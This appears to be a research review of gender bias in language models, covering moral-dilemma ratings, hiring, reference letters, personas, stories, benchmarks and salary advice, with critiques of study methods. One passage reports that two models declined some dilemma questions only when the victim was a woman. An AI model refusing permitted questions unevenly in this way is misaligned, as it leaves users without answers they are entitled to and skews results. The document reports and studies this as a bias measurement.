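The most extreme differences come from artificial dilemmas. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked GPT-4 whether it was acceptable to harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-4 answered 1 all 50 times, but it averaged 3.34 when asked about harassing a man and 3.61 when asked about sacrificing one person.

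In a second experiment, GPT-4's ratings averaged 1 for abusing a woman and 4.2 for abusing a man. For torture, the averages were 4.25 and 4.74, which did not differ significantly. Fulgu and Capraro argue that a general tendency to protect women, learned from human writing, would have affected the torture ratings too. They think developers' later training made the model especially sensitive to forms of violence that feature in debates about gender equality.

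Another possible explanation is that "abuse a woman" suggests sexual or domestic violence more strongly than "abuse a man" does, so changing one word may also change how the model interprets "abuse."

A third experiment described the act in more detail. A bomb-disposal expert can obtain a disarmament code only by kidnapping an innocent person and using physical violence to put them under extreme stress. Two of the averages below are derived from the paper's regression results.

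| Who uses violence | Against Adam | Against Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Amanda | 6.40 | 3.10 |

GPT-4's answers here depended on both people's genders, and it approved most when a woman hurt a man. But when the researchers asked it directly to rank harassment, abuse, torture and sacrifice by how wrong they were, it made no distinction between male and female victims. As with the sexism questionnaires, the difference appeared only when the question was indirect.

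Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, repeated the questions about abuse and torture with ten newer models, asking each question 50 times. Seven of the models gave answers that varied with the question:

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
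| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always gave the lowest answer, 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always gave the highest, 7, so this scale could not reveal a gender gap in any of them.

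All seven other models rated violence against a man as at least as acceptable as violence against a woman. The gap ranged from a quarter of a point for abuse in Claude Fable 5 to six points in Qwen3.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed an extreme form of GPT-4's pattern, with a gap for abuse and none for torture. But GPT-5.5 had a large gap for both, and Mistral had a significant gap only for torture. The argument that the bias is limited to violence central to debates about gender equality therefore does not hold for newer models in general.

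Gemini also declined to answer 8 times and Claude Fable 5 declined 16 times, always when the victim was a woman. A study that counted only completed answers would miss this difference.

### Hiring decisions

Language models also favour women in many hiring experiments. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 13 models pairs of job applications with the same qualifications, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. The jobs came from about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often. Of the 12 later models, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no significant difference.

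*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* reports a similar result from Japan. In that 2026 study, five models gave female-named candidates higher average scores on identical résumés, though the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. The overall effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Other studies find less agreement. In *FAIRE* (2025), the gender differences in résumé scores were mostly small and changed direction between professions. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) made models choose between an equally qualified man and woman, and the share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. A forced choice turns even a slight preference into a large gap because the model cannot accept both candidates, but this does not explain why the two models favored opposite sexes.

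*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) measured how models rate a candidate's ability, which interview decisions don't show directly. It used 120 real résumés and older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Separate prompts asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. The models generally rated women as more qualified than men and were about 14% more likely to hire them, yet most offered women less money. Across all industries the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar, but in consulting, when told to value diversity, Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men.

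The higher qualification ratings fit poorly with benevolent sexism, which *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* describes as implying weakness and lower competence. The lower pay fits better. It resembles the pattern at the Wall Street law firm, where evaluators praised women warmly but gave men the ratings that led to promotion. A hiring test that ended at the interview stage would have shown only the advantage for women.

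### What might explain the verdicts

#### Real differences in risk

Men are stronger than women on average and commit most serious violence, so a reader has some reason to fear a worse injury when a man shoves his girlfriend than when she shoves him. A model might have learned the same thing. In GAMA-Bench's intimate scenarios, the gender gap in the models' seriousness ratings was widest for minor violence, at 0.49 points. Bolzoni and Capraro also describe a study by Lam and Mesch (2026) in which several models recommended lighter sentences for women who had committed partner violence, but not for women who had committed other offences.

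Risk cannot explain most of the results, though. The gap for invasions of privacy was nearly as wide, at 0.43 points, and one of those scenarios was about listening to a partner's recordings of bird-call practice. GAMA-Bench's gaps also tended to shrink as the misconduct became more severe. In the Reddit study, the extra blame was no stronger in posts about safety than in other posts. Physical danger is also irrelevant to rent near a university or an application for an office job.

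Researchers could test whether the model is using gender to estimate danger by stating the relevant facts in the scenario, such as the two people's sizes and whether anyone was hurt. If it is, the gap between its judgments of the two versions should mostly disappear.

#### Overcorrection in training

Developers try to stop their models from disadvantaging women, and the training may have overcorrected. The change since GPT-3.5 in Gao and colleagues' study is good evidence for this, especially because the same change occurred with race: GPT-3.5 favoured candidates with names typical of white Americans, while most later models favoured those with names typical of Black Americans. Training against discrimination would predict the change for race, whereas benevolent sexism would not.

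Fulgu and Capraro gave GPT-3.5 a sentence written by a child who had drawn himself as a boy and asked it to imagine the writer. It described a girl nine times out of ten, and in five of those nine cases its explanation mentioned diversity. This pattern was less common in the 2026 replication, where only two of the ten models attributed stereotypically masculine sentences to girls more readily than feminine ones to boys, and three did the opposite.

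The best test is to compare one model before and after this training, as Si and colleagues did with a small Qwen3 model. In the intimate scenarios, the model put all the blame on 19% of men and 12% of women before it was trained as an assistant. A trained version did so for 49% of men and 23% of women. In the public scenarios, the gap grew only from 10 to 13 points. Training apparently widened an existing gap, at least in this model.

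The original gap could come from human writing. FeldmanHall and colleagues found in 2016 that people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, which they called moral chivalry. Training could then strengthen this tendency rather than create it. Gao and colleagues could not determine how much of the gap is due to training, because they compared different models, only one of which was from 2023.

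#### A penalty on men

Si and colleagues describe their results as harshness towards men, which is an accurate description of what happens to a man who asks for advice. The best support for a penalty specific to men comes from a study that also included non-binary people. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) had models judge the fairness of 550 statements, each with 26 variants that changed the pronouns or the description of the person. The models consistently judged male subjects less favourably and non-binary subjects more favourably. An idealised view of women would not explain why the models favoured non-binary people.

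In the Reddit results, GPT-5 mini blamed women in conflict with women more than men in conflict with men. This is hard to explain if models simply hold men to a stricter standard, since the narrator's gender should then matter most. Men are disadvantaged there mainly as the person affected, because the models treat the same conduct as less serious when it happens to a man.

A gender-neutral version of each story would help show whether a model protects women more or men less. Suppose a model blames the narrator in 20% of stories about a girlfriend and 10% of stories about a boyfriend. If it blames the narrator in 11% of stories about a "partner", it is giving women extra protection. If that figure is 19%, it is giving men less protection. The model might infer the partner's gender from other details, so researchers would need to check for that.

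A penalty on men can also occur together with benevolent sexism. One benevolent sexism item in the ASI is that men should sacrifice their own well-being to provide for women. Someone who believes this will probably blame a man more for letting a woman down and expect him to put up with more.

#### Benevolent sexism

Several findings are consistent with benevolent sexism. The models favour women most when others might harm them, and rate those women as more in need of protection and less in control. In some models, the effect is strongest in posts about marriage and housework. The weaker leniency towards female narrators also fits, because a narrator describing a conflict is usually defending her own interests. Sharma and colleagues suggest that women who assert themselves in this way may face a backlash, but they consider protective attitudes an incomplete explanation. Sympathy and reasonableness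 predicted the changed verdicts more consistently than protection did.

None of these studies of blame tests whether the favour depends on the woman keeping to a traditional role. Researchers could test this by varying the partner's role as well as their gender. The narrator might refuse to move house for a partner who wants to stay at home with their children, or for one who has been offered a job as a chief executive. Each story would have one version with a male partner and one with a female partner. If the favour towards women is benevolent sexism, it should shrink or reverse for the female executive. If it comes from training against discrimination, it should be at least as strong for her, since developers particularly want to avoid penalising women in jobs dominated by men. If it is a general preference for women, it should help women in both roles.

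The university case is slight evidence against benevolent sexism, because three models sided with a girlfriend who wanted a master's degree. The closest thing to a systematic test is a hiring study, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), in which six small models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Half of the 40 job advertisements used agentic words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used communal words such as "supportive".

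| Candidate | Communal advertisements | Agentic advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.53 | 6.72 |
| Men | 7.11 | 6.85 |

Women were 0.42 points ahead of men for the communal jobs and 0.13 points behind for the agentic ones. Only the drop for women was significant, though the study did not directly test whether the drops for women and men differed. The job titles changed along with the wording, but the result was similar when the models saw only the descriptions.

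Benevolent sexism predicts this pattern, in which women are favoured only for traditionally female work. A simpler stereotype about which jobs suit women could also produce it, without any wish to protect women or keep them dependent. Averaging the scores over all 40 advertisements would put women about 0.15 points ahead and hide the difference between the two kinds of job.

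## Letters, stories and advice written by language models

Reference letters are almost entirely positive, so any bias lies mostly in what the writer chooses to praise. The simplest way to look for it is to count communal and agentic words from fixed lists. Word counts ignore context, so "caring" counts as communal both in "a caring colleague" and in "caring for critically ill patients", and "leader" counts as agentic even in "not yet a leader". Without lists, researchers can have a model describe people from different groups and use a statistical test to find words used more for one group than another. Neither method captures plot, such as who rescues whom, so people or a second model have to read the stories and label their themes.

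### Reference letters

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) introduced the letter-writing task whose results another team later compared with models' ASI scores. They first gave ChatGPT only a name, gender, age and occupation, and collected 120 letters. For each of nine word lists, they calculated an odds ratio by dividing the men's odds by the women's. Agentic words were more common in letters about men (1.18), while communal words (0.91) and words about personal life (0.84) were more common in letters about women.

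For the main experiment, they supplied biographies from Wikipedia, changing names and genders so that men and women had the same careers. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, 4,228. Classifiers labelled each sentence for agency, formality and positive sentiment. The researchers then compared the percentage of agentic sentences in the two sets of letters, using a t statistic:

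t = (men's mean − women's mean) ÷ √(men's variance ÷ number of men's letters + women's variance ÷ number of women's letters)

For agency, the t-statistic comparing letters about men with letters about women was 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, both far too large to be chance. But t grows with the number of letters even when the gap between the sexes stays the same. If ChatGPT wrote equal numbers of letters about men and women, 10.47 corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

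ChatGPT's letters about men were also more positive than its letters about women (t = 5.93). Benevolent sexism would predict warmer but weaker praise for women, so this result looks more like lower expectations of them. Given the same biography, ChatGPT praised a woman's "kindness and willingness to help others" and predicted that a man would "thrive in any culinary setting".

Praise for warmth may be accurate, and studies of letters by human writers cannot easily rule this out because the candidates differ. Their results are also mixed. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* describes one study of 735 radiology applicants in which letters about women were more agentic than letters about men, and another of 332 surgical applicants in which the reverse was true. Wan and colleagues controlled for differences between candidates by using matched biographies. They also identified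 statements in the letters that the biographies did not support. In ChatGPT's letters about women, these invented statements were even less agentic than the letters as a whole, so the less agentic language did not come only from the biographies.

Newer models seem to do better. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) gave 30 pairs of prompts to ChatGPT-5.0 about applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery, named either Hannah or Eric. Agentic words made up 2.11% of the women's letters and 2.15% of the men's, while communal words made up 0.86% and 0.88% respectively. The women's letters had more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. When every applicant was called Alex and only the pronouns changed, the women's letters had more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal" and "dependable".

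These differences could easily be due to chance. Apart from checks on male and female words, Mao and colleagues made 60 comparisons in the two analyses. About three should reach significance by chance, and four did. But the study had only enough letters to detect medium or large differences, so it could have missed one as small as the gap in ChatGPT's 2023 letters.

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) also found almost no difference in stereotyped vocabulary when 12 models wrote reference letters, motivational letters and employee reviews. But according to *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), a 2024 benchmark by Wan and Chang found an imbalance between agentic and communal language even in the largest models it covered. The letters in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* also looked clearly stereotyped, though that study's method of counting pronouns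 may have exaggerated the gap. The results evidently depend heavily on the choice of word list.

### Imagined people

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 90 descriptions, or personas, from each model for every combination of five ethnic groups and three genders, 2,700 in all. Linguists call a group "marked" when speakers tend to mention it explicitly, as in "a female doctor", and treat another group as the default. Cheng and colleagues took white people and men as the defaults and looked for words that distinguished the personas of other groups from theirs.

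They compared each word's log odds in two sets of personas. If "delicate" made up 20 of every 10,000 words about women and 2 of every 10,000 about men, the difference would be about ln 10, or 2.3. They adjusted for how common each word was in the other personas, which stops rare words from producing extreme results. They then kept the words whose difference was more than 1.96 times its standard error. To count as typical of Black women, a word had to distinguish them both from white people and from men.

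The words that distinguished women included "delicate", "petite", "beauty" and "grace", while those for men included "beard", "muscular" and "sports". A sentiment program rated none of the distinguishing words for any group as negative, so a search for hostile language would have found nothing.

This is idealisation, and it resembles the benevolent belief that women have special, delicate virtues. It does not show lower expectations of women, because the researchers did not measure how able the personas seemed. The prompts also invited physical description, which men received too. Some of the praise was untraditional, such as "independent", which was a distinguishing word only for women in GPT-3.5's personas. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of attempts to reduce bias, but they object to it too, because calling only women independent implies that independence is notable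 in a woman.

The word "resilience" was typical of descriptions of Black women. Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise makes hardship seem normal. This criticism is plausible, but it is different from a charge of benevolent sexism, which portrays women as needing protection, because a resilient woman needs less of it. The researchers also collected 30 stories about each group and found a similar pattern, with phrases such as "worked hard" typical of the stories about women of colour.

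### Stories from neutral prompts

Fang (2025) reports in *A Future Only “Generated” for Some* that 57% of stories written from gender-neutral prompts reflected the stereotype under test. Five models wrote 150 stories each, 750 in total. Each of the 30 prompts described two characters with contrasting traits, such as two hospital leaders with different styles, and Fang checked whether the models gave each trait to the expected sex. Yinuo Fang wrote the report as an undergraduate in the Laidlaw Scholars programme.

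Fang's 57% is an arithmetic error. The five models' averages were 62%, 68%, 64%, 73% and 75%, so their mean cannot be below 62%. Dividing their sum by six instead of five gives 57%. The same mistake affects every row of the results.

| Type of stereotype | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 69% | 82% |
| Personality | 66% | 79% |
| Leadership | 62% | 74% |
| Protection and challenge | 56% | 67% |
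| Family background | 46% | 55% |
| Relationships | 45% | 54% |
| All | 57% | 68% |

Even the corrected figure is hard to interpret. If a story has one man and one woman and the model assigns the traits at random, the story will match the stereotype half the time, and Fang gives no such baseline. A different model scored each model's stories, answering 1 or 0 after reading a description of the stereotype, and nobody checked its answers by hand. The description may have biased the scoring toward finding the stereotype. Having the scorers look for the reverse stereotype in the same stories would have been a simple test of this.

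Fang concludes that the bias persists "especially in the form of benevolent sexism", but the 750 stories have no separate score for benevolent sexism. Three of the six types came from benevolent ASI items, and their corrected rates are 82% for morality, 67% for protection and 54% for relationships. Leadership, which came from a hostile statement about female bosses, scored 74%, so benevolent stereotypes were not clearly more common. Some targets are also only loosely sexist. Many readers would think a woman who empowers her staff is a better boss than a man who gives orders, but a story with that contrast counts as stereotyped.

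In an earlier, more informative stage of the project, Fang read and coded 250 longer stories from ten models, marking a female character as protected or sheltered 92 times and a male character 26 times. In 50 stories about a town's award for kindness, purity and moral strength, a woman won in 33, a man in 13 and both in four. These results suggest protection and idealisation of women. However, the prompt about newcomers to a student residence included an explicit question about who was sheltered, and the counts are not adjusted for how many characters were women. Women were also the protectors more often than men (49 times to 16), which does not fit the belief that men should protect women.

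Fang also had four models rate 66 statements from older sexism questionnaires and the ASI, on a scale where 7 meant the strongest rejection of sexism. The average was 6.69 for hostile statements and 5.73 for benevolent ones. GPT-4o had the widest gap (6.47 for hostile and 4.73 for benevolent), while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.00 on both. These ratings are direct evidence that some models rejected hostile sexism more firmly than benevolent sexism.

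Other researchers have counted the male and female characters in models' stories. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that models strongly favoured male characters when the prompt specified no traits, whereas Pikuliak found that most character profiles were of women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models each wrote 75 stories about each of 106 occupations, and the stories featured more women but repeated the same stereotypes. Researchers can learn little about benevolent sexism from the number of heroines unless they also look at what the heroines do. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), female characters in GPT-3's stories were known mainly for their appearance and male characters for their power.

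### What GenderBench can detect

GenderBench (2025) is a set of 14 automated tests, called probes, that Pikuliak ran on 12 models. Several of the probes could detect benevolent stereotypes. GenderBench reports scores on a scale from 0, the least biased result possible, to 1, the most biased.

| What the probe measures | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|
| Stereotyped vocabulary in letters and reviews | .000 to .022 |
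| Agreement with stereotypes, such as "Women are emotional" | .017 to .085 |
| Matching a character's gender to a trait, such as "nurturing" | .000 to .320 |
| Matching a character's gender to an occupation | .571 to .842 |
| Taking one sex's side in couples' disputes | .126 to .635 |

The scores are not strictly comparable between rows, because Pikuliak converted each to the common scale in a different way. Still, the models seldom agreed with a stereotype when asked directly but often followed job stereotypes when inventing characters. The same mismatch appears with sexism questionnaires.

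The final grades run from A (healthy) to D (catastrophic), and readers can group them by three kinds of harm: unequal outcomes, stereotypical reasoning and unequal representation. None of these categories separates hostile from benevolent sexism. For example, writing a story with a nurturing heroine and agreeing with an insulting stereotype both count as stereotypical reasoning. The score for the probe on couples' disputes doesn't depend on which sex the model favours, though separate results show that models tended to side with women.

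Averaging all the scores hides even more variation. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly the same average (.147 and .144), but in couples' disputes GPT-4o scored .542 and Llama .126. Researchers could learn more from the existing probes by sorting the stereotypes into hostile, benevolent and neither, then reporting each group separately.

### Advice on salaries

In October 2026, WXYZ's *Interactive* (2026) reported that AI might be "shortchanging" American women in salary negotiations. The report drew on *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 responses. The first experiment used 6,000 requests for negotiation advice, written as if from candidates who gave their gender, age and occupation. Men got salary targets $2,408 higher on average than equally qualified women.

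The second experiment used 80,000 requests and signalled gender only through names and pronouns. All four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 in Llama to $15,915 in Claude. Details other than gender also affect recommendations. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), an earlier test of ChatGPT, found that GPT-4o's median recommendation differed by $23,000 depending on whether the employee or the employer was asking.

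The models also suggested that women and men negotiate for different things. In the first experiment, 80% of all mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the second, the models ranked 25 terms by importance. The odds of remote work being ranked higher were 2.32 times as great for women as for men, and the odds for parental leave were 2.26 times as great. The odds for company shares were 0.61 times as great for women, and those for pay rises 0.75 times.

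Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly each term suggested a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more a term suggested caregiving, the more the models favoured it for women (absolute correlation .71). The candidates had mentioned no children and no wish for shorter hours. The advice combined lower pay expectations for women with a push towards a traditional role, in a helpful tone. This fits the theory of benevolent sexism well, although the study did not test whether the advice idealised women or treated them as weak.

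Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is discrimination, even if the models had learned that women on average care more about flexibility. They add that past preferences partly reflect the constraints women faced. A preference for flexible hours also does not explain a lower salary target, unless the model assumes that women must accept lower pay in exchange for flexibility.

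### Plainer replies to hedged requests

Another news story that month, *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026), described research from Johns Hopkins University on how people word their requests. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. The version associated with women had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words like "we" and adjectives like "lovely", while the version associated with men was direct.

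Four older models (GPT-4 and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral) tended to answer the hedged requests in plainer language, with shorter words. GPT-4's emails were also less formal, scoring 60.2 rather than 63.1 on a measure based on parts of speech. The word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, although the paper's summary describes the replies as shorter. Imitation of the request did not fully explain the effect, because the request's complexity accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the reply's complexity, and usually much less.

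When Van Koevering and Field told GPT-4 to sign off with a man's or a woman's name, the name made virtually no difference. The model was responding to the wording, so a man who hedges would presumably get the same plain email. The emails differed in style but showed no sign of protection or idealisation, and plain language is often an improvement.

The rewritten requests were also somewhat artificial. Three people rated the hedged versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 4.33 for the direct ones. One request for a visa letter became "Could you possibly help us out", followed by two apologies. Some of the effect may come from odd prompts rather than from the way women write.

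### Effects on readers

Little is known about whether any of these differences changes a decision. Dunham quotes Van Koevering saying that an AI judge preferred the replies to male-style requests "most of the time". The paper's appendix gives a weaker result. When asked which document's author seemed more competent, GPT-4 chose the reply to the direct request 25 times and the reply to the hedged one 11 times, and called 67 pairs a tie. GPT-4 judged only documents it had written itself, and no people took part.

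Letters that people wrote provide better evidence. Wan and colleagues cite research in which readers found agentic descriptions more hireable than communal ones. But a reader who notices the difference between "natural leader" and "joy to work with" may not notice a few extra communal words in a page of praise. Mao and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the differences they found would matter to a selection committee. Born and colleagues did not test whether users followed the advice, though they cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect what they obtain.

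Shorter tests cannot safely replace studies of real use. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), which examines how children's stories change with the child's gender, cites 2025 work in which standard bias scores did not correlate significantly with bias in longer writing, including bedtime stories.

A direct experiment on letters would be fairly cheap. Researchers could have a model write one letter for a man and one for a woman from the same biography, remove the names and pronouns, and show each recruiter one of the two. Asking only whether they would hire the candidate might miss benevolent sexism, so researchers should also ask how much supervision the candidate would need and whether the recruiters would trust the candidate with a difficult project.
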